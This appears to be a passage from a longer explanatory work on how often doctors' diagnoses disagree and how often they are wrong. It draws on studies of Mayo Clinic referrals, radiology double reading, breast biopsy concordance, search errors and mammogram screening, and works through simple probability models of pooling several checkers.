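When a second doctor diagnoses a different disease, either doctor may be wrong, but patients usually conclude that the first one was. They treat the second opinion much as an exam board treats a definitive mark. Most studies of second opinions measure only disagreement, because many patients never have a biopsy or other test that could show which doctor was right.

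### 286 referrals to the Mayo Clinic

Van Such, Lohr and Beckman (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, studied 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. They compared the diagnosis on referral with the final diagnosis and sorted the patients into three groups:

| Final diagnosis compared with the referral diagnosis | Patients | Share |
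|---|---|---|
| The same | 36 | 12.6% |
| Better defined or refined | 188 | 65.7% |
| Distinctly different | 62 | 21.7% |

The paper gives the last share as 21%, and so do most accounts of it.

A refined diagnosis often adds detail to the original without correcting an error. If a family doctor refers a patient with anaemia and a specialist traces it to a bleeding ulcer, the original diagnosis was true but incomplete, and the doctor was right to ask for help. Even a distinctly different diagnosis may replace only a best guess that the doctor wrote down because the referral form required one. The specialists also had an advantage because they saw the patient later, when the illness may have progressed, and could order more tests. Care cost significantly more for the 62 patients whose diagnosis changed completely, perhaps because theirs were the hardest cases.

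Publicity for the paper blurred its distinction between new and refined diagnoses. Mayo Clinic announced in a press release that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion go home with "a new or refined diagnosis". FOX 9's headline, *88 percent of Mayo Clinic referrals for 2nd opinion get new diagnosis*, omitted "or refined", which implied about 250 new diagnoses instead of 62.

Other accounts reported discordance as error. The script of a Mayo Clinic (2017) video begins with the claim that more than one in five patients "is incorrectly diagnosed", without mentioning that these were referred patients. The equivalent sentence on the video's web page is more cautious and includes the phrases "referred for a second opinion" and "may have been". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says* quotes James Naessens,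 who led the research, warning that doctors are not "going to be 20 percent wrong every time" they see a patient.

Naessens's warning is about how the patients were selected. According to the press release, the sample consisted of every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, plus an equal number of randomly chosen referrals from physicians. It therefore represents patients whose problems had already puzzled a clinician. Suppose a practice sees 1,000 patients and refers the 50 whose diagnoses it doubts most. If its diagnosis is wrong for 11 of those 50 and for 19 of the other 950, the error rate is 22% among referred patients but 3% overall.

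The figure of 19 in this example is invented, and the real number can't be worked out from the Mayo study. Naessens also worried about patients whose doctors don't refer them. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so the study would have missed that kind of error.

The claim that a fifth of these patients had been misdiagnosed is also true only if the Mayo doctors were right every time. Van Such and colleagues compared the referral diagnosis with Mayo's final diagnosis, without using an independent standard that might have shown either to be wrong.

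### What a 21% disagreement rate implies

How much the second doctor's mistakes matter is easiest to see with a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a patient has cancer. Let *e*₁ be the first doctor's error rate and *e*₂ the second doctor's, and suppose that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that only the first is wrong is *e*₁(1 − *e*₂), and the chance that only the second is wrong is *e*₂(1 − *e*₁). The discordance rate *D* is the sum:

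$$D = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

Solving for the first doctor's error rate gives

$$e_1 = \frac{D - e_2}{1 - 2e_2}$$

With *D* = 0.21, the answer depends heavily on the second doctor:

| Second doctor's error rate | First doctor's error rate | Disagreements in which the second doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 100% |
| 5% | about 18% | 80% |
| 10% | about 14% | 59% |
| 12% | about 12% | 50% |
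| 21% | 0% | 0% |

The press claims correspond to the top row. If the second doctor is wrong about one patient in ten, the first doctor's error rate is 14%, a third lower than in the top row. If both doctors are wrong equally often, the rate is about 12%. In the bottom row, the first doctor is always right and every disagreement is the second doctor's mistake. This is very unlikely at a specialist centre with more tests available, but the 21% figure alone does not rule it out.

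Radiologists have made estimates of this kind from real disagreements. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study of emergency X-rays in which two observers had major disagreements in 5% to 9% of cases. The study estimated each observer's error rate at 3% to 6%. If the two observers have equal error rates, the formula gives slightly lower figures, 2.6% to 4.7%.

Most of the Mayo patients had many possible diagnoses rather than two, so both doctors could be wrong and still disagree. If they never made the same wrong diagnosis and the second doctor's error rate was 10%, the first doctor's would be about 12% instead of 14%.

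### Errors that both doctors make

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Two doctors may trust the same misleading blood test, or fail to recognise the same rare disease. If *b* is the share of patients about whom both are wrong, the discordance rate for a yes-or-no diagnosis becomes

$$D = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

If they share all their errors, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *b* are equal and *D* is zero, as with the two graders who made identical mistakes and agreed on every solution.

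A given rate of disagreement also implies a higher error rate when doctors share some of their errors. If two equally accurate doctors disagree on 21% of patients, each has an error rate of about 12% if their errors are independent, but 20.5% if both are wrong about the same 10% of patients.

A second doctor who has seen the first opinion may adopt its mistakes. Brady describes a classification of 1,269 radiological errors at a US Army medical centre, in which 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) cites a review of CT studies that found major discrepancies in 2.4% of cases, and fewer when the second reader knew what the first had written.

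By contrast, *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (Castillo) reports a double-blind comparison in which the two readings matched in only 75.6% of cases. Discrepancies were more common than hospitals' quality-assurance programmes report, although most would not have affected the patient's care.

Discordance may be lower among readers who know the first opinion because the first report drew their attention to a real abnormality that they would otherwise have overlooked. It may also be lower because the report led them to accept a mistake.

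### Two radiologists and the same scan

Radiology suits this research because hospitals keep the images, so a second radiologist can read exactly the same scan weeks later, even if the patient's illness has since changed. *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* compared two reports on each of 153 sets of MRI scans for cancer of the womb lining. The reports disagreed in 58 cases (37.9%), and in those cases the second report came a median of five weeks after the first.

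Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading, in which two or more radiologists read the same images. They left out studies that dealt only with screening or with checking trainees' work. Rates of significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%. At the low end, specialist neuroradiologists reread 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, specialists at a children's hospital had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on 773 examinations referred to them.

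Hospitals tend to refer complicated cases, which give readers more to disagree about, so the 55-fold difference does not mean that the radiologists who first read the children's scans were 55 times worse. Selection can have a large effect even without a referral. In a Norwegian study of 1,071 abdominal CT scans, the first radiologist chose which scans a colleague should reread, and the colleagues made clinically important changes to 14% of the reports. When an American programme picked 11,222 examinations at random, groups of radiologists thought that only 2.7% of the reports should change.

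Discrepancy rates are also low when close colleagues check one another. Babiarz and Yousem (2012), in *Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, had university neuroradiologists review 1,000 scans that their department had already reported. The reviewers found clinically significant discrepancies in 2%. In a later programme that followed the same procedure, reviewers left the readings of 87.6% of 2,162 scans unchanged. Colleagues who trained and work together may be reliably good, or they may share habits and overlook the same things.

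Studies of second readings in general have found higher figures. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) summarises a meta-analysis by Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues of 29 studies, which included 12,676 second readings. The second reading differed from the first in 32.2% of cases and changed the patient's management in 18.6%. Discrepancies were least common in trauma imaging (19.7%) and most common in body imaging (43.8%).

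### What counts as a discrepancy

Geijer and Geijer's range differs from Rosenkrantz's 32.2% partly because the range covers only discrepancies that each study considered significant, while Rosenkrantz's meta-analysis gives an overall discrepancy rate.

The same scans can yield very different discrepancy rates, depending on which discrepancies are counted. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* examined 993 urgent scans that trainees had read overnight and consultants had then checked. The consultants found some discrepancy in 144 scans (14.5%). Of these discrepancies, 56 (5.6% of all scans) would alter the patient's management, and 18 (1.8% of all scans) were major.

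Geijer and Geijer list similar cases. For 512 injured patients, second readers disagreed with 30% of the abdominal and pelvic scan reports but changed the care of 2.3% of the patients. For 143 cancer patients, they had major disagreements about 17% of the scans, and 3% of the patients had their treatment changed. Health Imaging's *Medical center urges others to utilize secondary imaging reads* describes a review that used a broader definition and found one of the highest rates. It counted any change in the answer to the doctor's clinical question, and 68.9% of the 357 MRI reports had at least one.

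The same radiologist's work can also look much worse when researchers count patients with a missed injury instead of individual injuries. One French team reread the scans of 105 people with multiple injuries and found that the first reading had missed 280 of 765 lesions (37%), including 31 major ones. Another French team counted patients and found that 85 of 177 (48%) had at least one missed injury. If misses are independent, a radiologist who misses 10% of injuries will overlook at least one in about half of all patients with seven injuries each.

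A discrepancy rate also combines opposite kinds of disagreement. In *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations*, specialists made meaningful changes to 60 of 358 reports (17%). They changed 12 reports from normal to abnormal and 12 from abnormal to normal, and added further findings to 34. If the specialists were right, the first radiologists had both missed disease and raised false alarms, and the 17% rate does not show how often they did each.

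Finally, in many of the studies with a specialist as second reader, the specialist's opinion was also the reference standard, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's error. Geijer and Geijer warn that this may inflate the rates. Second readers also make mistakes, and in the French study they missed injuries in 14 of 177 patients.

### When a discrepancy is not an error

Brady, a radiologist in Cork, argues that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion. In his view, "error" implies there is only one correct answer and the radiologist should have reached it. But a radiology report is usually a judgement based on incomplete evidence, including what the referring doctor wrote about the patient. Later information can prove a diagnosis wrong even though it was the best available at the time. If a shadow on a scan is harmless in nine patients out of ten, a radiologist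 who calls it harmless will sometimes be wrong despite judging well.

Anyone who checked that radiologist's reading against a biopsy would still count it as a diagnostic error, and the patient's disease would still be undiagnosed. This part of Brady's argument is therefore more about whether the radiologist deserves blame than about how often radiologists are wrong.

Brady also discusses how people identify errors, which affects the measured error rates. A common definition of an interpretive error is a reading that departs substantially from the consensus of other radiologists. Pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue, can show whether a reading was correct in only some cases. A reviewer who already knows the outcome may also overestimate how easy an abnormality was to see. Brady cites a 1993 study in which radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of patients who were later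 diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms when they did not know the outcome and on 75% when they did.

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. In another study that Brady describes, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and with 32% of their own. With so few scans, the difference between the two rates may be due to chance, but differences in skill between radiologists can't explain why they disagreed with their own reports.

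Brady's case is strongest when both radiologists see an abnormality but disagree about what it means, and weaker when one of them overlooks a visible tumour. He himself reports that 60% to 80% of radiological errors are failures to notice something that was visible in retrospect, though the mammogram study suggests that hindsight inflates such counts. The balance differs between studies. In the womb cancer study, 44 of the 58 disagreements concerned only the number or location of lesions, whereas in musculoskeletal imaging (bones, joints and muscles) most disagreements were about interpretation.

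### Which opinion proved right

*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016) is especially useful because it checked many of the disagreements against later pathology. Two radiology fellows independently compared the original and second reports on 2,326 CT and MRI examinations. In 610 of them (26.2%), the difference between the reports was likely to change the patient's treatment. Pathology later provided a diagnosis in 407 of these cases, and the second opinion was correct in 334 (82.0%).

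That leaves 203 important disagreements without a pathology result. Depending on how many of those the second opinion got right, it was right in 55% to 88% of all 610.

Other studies that checked disagreements against a later diagnosis had similar results. According to *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*, the second opinion was correct in 83% of clinically relevant disagreements about gynaecological cancer scans, judged by tissue samples and six months of follow-up. In neuroradiology, the second opinion was more accurate in 84% of cases. Among 396 patients referred to cancer surgeons, the two reports disagreed for 41%, and the second was correct in 94% of those disagreements. At the children's hospital with the 22% disagreement rate, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a final diagnosis. Rosenkrantz's meta-analysis puts the overall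 figure at 90.5%.

*Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that second opinions changed the stage of head and neck cancer in 56% of cases. Among patients who had surgery, pathology confirmed the second opinion 93% of the time.

This is good evidence that most of these disagreements involved a mistake in the first report, rather than two equally defensible opinions. It does not show that second opinions are generally better than first ones, because the second readers were mostly specialists in that type of scan, and many worked at major referral centres. Two equally skilled radiologists with the same information would each be right in about half of their yes-or-no disagreements, regardless of who read the scan first.

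Counting only the cases with a pathology result may also make second opinions look more accurate than they are. If the second radiologist correctly spots a tumour that the first one missed, the patient will probably have a biopsy that confirms it. But if the second radiologist wrongly dismisses a tumour that the first one reported, the doctors may cancel the biopsy, and the mistake may never be counted.

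With that caution, the radiology results allow a rough estimate for the Mayo Clinic. If its doctors were right in 82% to 94% of the cases in which they reached a distinctly different diagnosis, they corrected a wrong referral diagnosis for about 17% to 20% of the patients. The claim that a fifth of these patients arrived with a wrong diagnosis may therefore be close to the truth, although the Mayo study did not establish it and the figure would not apply to patients in general.

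The 82% to 94% range leaves out the cases in which the two opinions agreed, including any that both readers got wrong, so it is not an accuracy rate for either reader. Counting those shared errors requires scoring each reader against a known diagnosis.

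## Clinicians tested against a known diagnosis

Some researchers test clinicians on cases with a known diagnosis. The diagnosis may come from an expert panel, a biopsy or years of follow-up, or the researchers may have planted a finding themselves.

### 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Diagnoses fell into four categories of increasing severity. Benign tissue without atypia has no abnormal-looking cells. In atypia, some cells look abnormal but are not cancer, although the woman has a higher risk of developing it. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells line a milk duct but have not spread beyond it. Invasive carcinoma is cancer that has spread from the duct into surrounding tissue.

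The team took 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists read every case independently, without seeing the original diagnosis, and then held four full-day meetings to settle the cases they disagreed on. Their agreed diagnoses became the reference standard. Each participant read 60 cases without a time limit, but saw only one slide per case. Participants also could not order extra stains or consult a colleague, both of which they could do at work.

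Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the panel's diagnosis. The last column shows how often the panel members' own first readings matched the diagnosis they later agreed on:

| Panel's diagnosis | Participants matched | Participants too severe | Participants too mild | Panel members matched at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | not possible | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
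| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | not possible | 4% | 97% |

Atypia has a neighbouring category on each side, so a pathologist can err in either direction, but this only partly explains the errors, because the same is true of DCIS and participants did much better there. An editorial quoted by the laboratory trade magazine CLP offers a fuller explanation, which is that breast tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, while doctors need separate categories to choose a treatment. Elmore and her colleagues gave participants no standard definitions, so two pathologists could see the same cells and put them in different categories.

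Many pathologists objected when the study seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. They had good reason, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. On the other test cases, participants matched the panel 87% of the time. The choice of cases has a similar effect in other studies. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review in which pathologists misread up to 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS in consecutive, random or stratified samples, but up to 34% in cases sent for a second opinion.

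Participants had some sense of when they might be wrong. Their readings matched the panel's 63% of the time when they would have liked a second opinion and 82% of the time when they would not. But for nearly half of the readings that differed from the panel's, they did not want a second opinion.

### When the reference standard is also a judgment

The panel's diagnoses are expert opinions too. Its three members all agreed on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. In 17 cases, the panel was split at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis instead, or leaving those cases out, changed the results little. This is reassuring, but the check could not reveal a mistake shared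 by the panel and most participants.

An autopsy can reveal such a mistake because it provides evidence that nobody had while the patient was alive. Brady describes a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care. In 16% of them, the autopsy revealed a missed major diagnosis that might have led to different treatment and a longer life. In another 10%, it revealed one that probably would not have changed the treatment. These rates apply only to patients who died, and doctors may well have missed more in them than in patients who recovered.

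Follow-up can check diagnoses in living patients, but it may answer a different question. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten disputed biopsies from women whose later tissue samples were benign and whose next annual mammogram was normal. Those results are good evidence that the women did not have cancer, but not that the original cells were normal, because a woman with atypia may never develop cancer. An expert panel may be the best standard available for atypia, and the 52% of readings that did not match the panel's include both diagnostic errors and simple disagreements.

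### Looking only for the expected finding

Drew, Võ and Wolfe avoided this difficulty in 2013 by using an object whose presence was not a matter of opinion. They asked 24 radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists (83%) did not notice it. Eye-tracking data described by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it.

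*The invisible breast cancer* (2021) is more relevant to patients than the gorilla experiment because it describes an experiment on whether radiologists miss signs of disease while searching for something else. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Sixty-six percent of the radiologists missed the mass, and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to miss them.

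In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues point out that these radiologists had a list of possible findings, so they knew a breast mass might appear. Specific questions had a similar effect on the beginners in Chauvin's study of manuscripts. The miss rates don't show whether a broader search also leads to more false alarms.

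Hults and colleagues also cite a comparison using brain specialists and MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists reading the scans routinely missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who had been told what kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

But a narrow assignment does not always have this effect. In another experiment, researchers told radiologists that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find more of the abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they detected only 44% of the abnormalities. Radiologists normally check scans for unrelated disease, so they may have paid some attention to both organs regardless of the instructions.

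### Stopping after a first finding

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. This is usually called satisfaction of search, from the theory that readers are satisfied with their first finding and stop looking. Brady describes a classification of 1,269 errors in which 22% were of this kind.

To test the theory, researchers show readers an image with one abnormality and the same image with a second, more obvious one added. If readers miss the original abnormality more often in the second version, poor image quality cannot be the reason. Berbaum and his colleagues found this pattern with chest X-rays, but radiologists spent as long on the images with two abnormalities as on those with one, which seemed to rule out the idea that they had stopped searching early.

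A later experiment with chest CT scans made that conclusion less certain. When a nodule was added, readers' total time stayed about the same, but they spent an average of 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others. Most of these readers were still in training.

Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review two other explanations for missed second targets. Finding one target may lead people to search for similar things, or keeping it in mind may use up attention and memory. People searching simple displays missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared once they found it, which supports the second explanation. Similarity cannot explain all the misses, because people also miss second targets that are identical to the first.

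The most recent evidence again supports early stopping as an explanation for misses. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and gave participants an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both radiologists and people without medical training were more likely to miss a hard-to-see face if the picture also contained an easy one. The effect was largest for those who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face. Adamo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the link between early stopping and this effect remained after researchers accounted for how well participants sustained their attention, which suggests that the link isn't just due to early stoppers being less attentive.

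### When disease is rare

Clinicians who know they are being tested may work differently from usual. Some researchers therefore send actors to doctors' surgeries as unannounced standardised patients, without telling the doctor which patient is the actor. Each actor learns a fixed set of symptoms and answers. Because the researchers wrote the case, they know what the doctor should ask and conclude, and they can present the same case to many doctors. The method is better for testing how doctors question patients and make decisions than how well they detect physical disease, since an actor can describe chest pain but cannot produce a tumour on a scan.

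Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms under fictitious names into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 50 of the women, and the other 50 had shown no sign of it for at least two years after their mammograms. The test cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

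| | Cancer in about 1% of cases, normal work | Cancer in 50% of cases, laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed during normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists could therefore see these cancers under other conditions. However, the 30% miss rate is not typical of all cancers, because radiologists had originally read some of the mammograms as normal.

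Besides seeing cancer more often, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and her colleagues reply that people should be more motivated when they believe a patient is real, and that laboratory experiments on rare targets show the same pattern. The effects of rarity and setting would have been hard to separate, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would require thousands of normal mammograms.

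Rarity could cause misses in two ways. People may give up sooner when they rarely find anything, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* suggests. Or they may look just as carefully but demand stronger evidence before reporting a problem, which should reduce false alarms as well as detections. Under a common statistical model of such decisions, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, demanding stronger evidence would by itself have lowered the false-alarm rate from 27% to about 10%. It fell only to 20%, which hints that the radiologists also searched less well, but 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

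When disease is rare, it can be reasonable to be more cautious about calling a case abnormal. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. If four do, reading at the laboratory rates instead of the normal ones would catch about 0.7 more cancers and raise about 70 more false alarms per 1,000 women.

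The rarity effect probably holds for clinicians in practice. *The message matters* calls it robust in real-world tasks such as breast screening, and Evans and her colleagues cite evidence from experts in cervical screening. But its size in ordinary work is uncertain, because the direct comparison comes from one hospital and changed the setting as well as the rarity. If rarity affects journal reviewers similarly, trials that put ten or more errors in one manuscript may overstate how often reviewers catch an isolated mistake.

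### Failing to see and misjudging

Radiologists distinguish perception errors, in which the reader does not notice a visible abnormality, from interpretation errors, in which the reader notices something but misjudges it. A perception error is always a miss, but an interpretation error can also be a false alarm, for example if a radiologist mistakes a normal structure for a tumour.

*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) covers 254 errors that staff at a large medical centre noticed over 19 months. Two neuroradiologists confirmed each error and judged that it could have changed the patient's care. They classified 190 (74.8%) as perception errors and 64 (25.2%) as interpretation errors.

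Radiologists read an average of 6.0 cases an hour in shifts when they made a perception error, and 5.0 in shifts when they made an interpretation error. Perception errors also came later in the shift, on average around the 24th case rather than the 18th. Among specialists, the odds that an error was one of interpretation were about twice as high for those with five years' experience or less as for those with more. The odds were also about twice as high for MRI as for CT, perhaps because MRI makes many abnormalities easier to see but produces more complicated images.

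These comparisons do not show that fast reading causes more errors, because Patel and his colleagues did not include correctly read scans. The 254 errors came from about 75,000 examinations, a rate below 0.5%, so many others probably went unnoticed. An error was discovered only if someone looked at the images again or the patient had another scan.

Eye-tracking research further divides misses by whether the reader never looked at the abnormality, looked too briefly to recognise it, or studied it and dismissed it. Patel and colleagues suggest that a consistent search pattern or a checklist could reduce perception errors, but someone who has examined an abnormality and misjudged it may need more knowledge or a colleague's opinion.

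## What additional checkers add

An editor who expects one reviewer to miss most of a paper's errors can send the paper to several. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors, and on what the editor does when only one of them objects.

### Pooling independent reviewers

Suppose each reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding any given error, and one reviewer's findings do not affect another's. A single reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The share of errors that at least one of them finds is therefore

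$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, so *p* is 0.287. Two reviewers would together find 49% of the errors (1 − 0.713²), and three would find 64%. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before because fewer errors remain.

Reviewers differ in skill, but this does not change the average result if the editor picks them at random. Strong reviewers are then no more likely than weak ones to be grouped with other strong reviewers, so *p* can stand for the average reviewer's chance of finding the error.

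### Errors that are hard for everyone

Differences between errors matter more. Schroter and colleagues found that *BMJ* reviewers caught biased randomisation far more often than other errors. Suppose half of a paper's errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds an easy error with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.074. The average is still 0.287, but three reviewers would together find 87.5% of the easy errors and only 21% of the hard ones, or 54% overall instead of 64%. The second and third reviewers often report easy errors that the first has already found.

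In a more extreme case, reviewers find half of the errors with probability 0.574 and never find the rest:

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Half never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% | 41% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% | 50% |

Half of the errors in the last column are shared misses, which no checker finds, so adding checkers cannot raise the share caught above 50%. If every reviewer in a specialty learned the same faulty statistical method, an editor could consult all of them without hearing that it was wrong. Someone with different training might notice the fault at once.

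One reviewer's detection rate is the same in all three columns, so it cannot show how much a second reviewer would add. The overlap between two reviewers' findings is more informative, because the second reviewer adds less when the overlap is larger. The overlap would be 8% of the errors if all were equally hard, 13% in the middle column and 16% in the last.

### How much checkers overlap in practice

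Two reviews of the same manuscript often have no criticism in common. Low detection rates could produce this result even if the reviewers applied the same standards. If two independent reviewers each had a 28.7% chance of finding each of nine errors, they would find no errors in common about 46% of the time.

Radiology provides a more direct test, because researchers can compare one reader's detection rate with that of two readers together. The single-reader and two-reader rates below come from studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, and the predictions come from the pooling formula:

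| Images | One reader | Two readers, predicted | Two readers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans for lung nodules | 64% | 87% | 79% |
| Chest X-rays for lung cancer | 33% | 55% | 46% |
| Bowel X-rays with barium | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Breast MRI | 80% | 96% | 91% |

A second reader helped in all four studies, but by less than the formula predicts. In the lung nodule study, a third reader raised detection to 87%. Two readers should have been enough to reach that rate if every nodule had been equally hard to find. That study included only nine patients, with 457 nodules between them.

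The three scientists who searched 100 trial reports for contradictions also found many of the same ones. Each found about 46% of the 479 discrepancies that the group confirmed. If they searched independently and every discrepancy was equally hard to find, this overlap implies that the reports contained about 720 discrepancies. Each scientist would then have found 31% of the total, and the three together 67%. If some discrepancies were harder to find than others, the real total was probably higher.

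### Acting on one objection or waiting for a majority

The pooling formula assumes that the editor acts on every correct objection, even one raised by a single reviewer. An editor who cannot tell which objections are correct will also act on false alarms, and these accumulate too as reviewers are added. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound passages, about 14% of sound passages will draw an objection from at least one of three independent reviewers.

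A majority vote removes most of these false alarms, but it also discards many correct objections. The table shows what would happen with three reviewers, a detection rate of 28.7% and an invented false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one reviewer | 29% | 5% |
| Act if any reviewer objects | 64% | 14% |
| Act if at least two object | 20% | 0.7% |
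| Act on any objection that survives a further check | 57% | 3% |

When each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to find it, a majority vote of three reviewers catches fewer errors than one reviewer would alone, because a reviewer who finds the error will usually be outnumbered. Voting works better on errors that most reviewers notice. If each had a 70% chance of finding an error, a majority of three would find it 78% of the time.

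The last row assumes that the further check upholds 90% of correct objections and 20% of wrong ones. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* used a check of this kind. The three scientists searched separately, pooled what they had found, and accepted a candidate discrepancy only if they and their senior colleague all agreed. This works well for contradictions between numbers, which are hard to spot but easy to confirm once someone points them out. It would help less with objections that are themselves matters of judgment.

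False alarms also limit what a journal can achieve by adding ordinary reviewers. In Chauvin's study, the usual reviewers, an average of 2.5 per manuscript, together caught 19% of reporting problems. If they worked independently, each caught about 8%, and a journal would need about 22 of them to match the 84% that one beginner caught using COBPeer's specific questions. Roughly 86% of the adequate items would then get a complaint from at least one of the 22, while the beginners wrongly flagged 37%.

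### Double reading of mammograms

Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram and recall women for further tests if they suspect cancer. Programmes handle disagreements between the readers differently.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports on 99,013 screening examinations in a southern region of the Netherlands, where one reader's suspicion was enough for a recall. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Double reading therefore found 13% more cancers and caused 23% more false alarms. The first readers found one cancer for every 4.8 women they recalled, compared with one for every 7.5 among the additional women recalled by the second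 readers.

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, English breast screening centres have a third reader or a small group decide. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) covered 805,206 women at 33 centres. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. The second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres detected.

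Arbitration therefore let the centres act on the second readers' discoveries while recalling fewer women than the first readers alone would have. But the net gain was somewhat smaller than 627 cancers, because whenever an arbitrator wrongly overruled a first reader who had suspected cancer, the centre missed a cancer that single reading would have caught.

A consensus meeting may overrule a radiologist who correctly suspected cancer. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists scored each mammogram independently, and if either had any suspicion, they held a consensus meeting. These meetings dismissed 30,242 cases, including about three quarters of those that only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women whose cases were dismissed,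 doctors found cancer in 117 before the next screening, and the next screening found it in another 277.

Some of these 394 cancers may not have been visible at the time of the dismissal. But the odds of a cancer appearing before the next screening were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as when both radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, so some of the overruled objections were probably right. Acting on every objection would have meant recalling about 50,000 women instead of 19,780, so consensus may have been the better policy even though it delayed some diagnoses.

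The Norwegian figures also allow a rough test for shared misses. Both radiologists had flagged 2,327 of the cancers that screening detected, and only one had flagged the other 697 (23%). If two equally accurate readers make independent mistakes, the number of cancers that both miss should be about

$$\frac{(697/2)^2}{2{,}327} \approx 52$$

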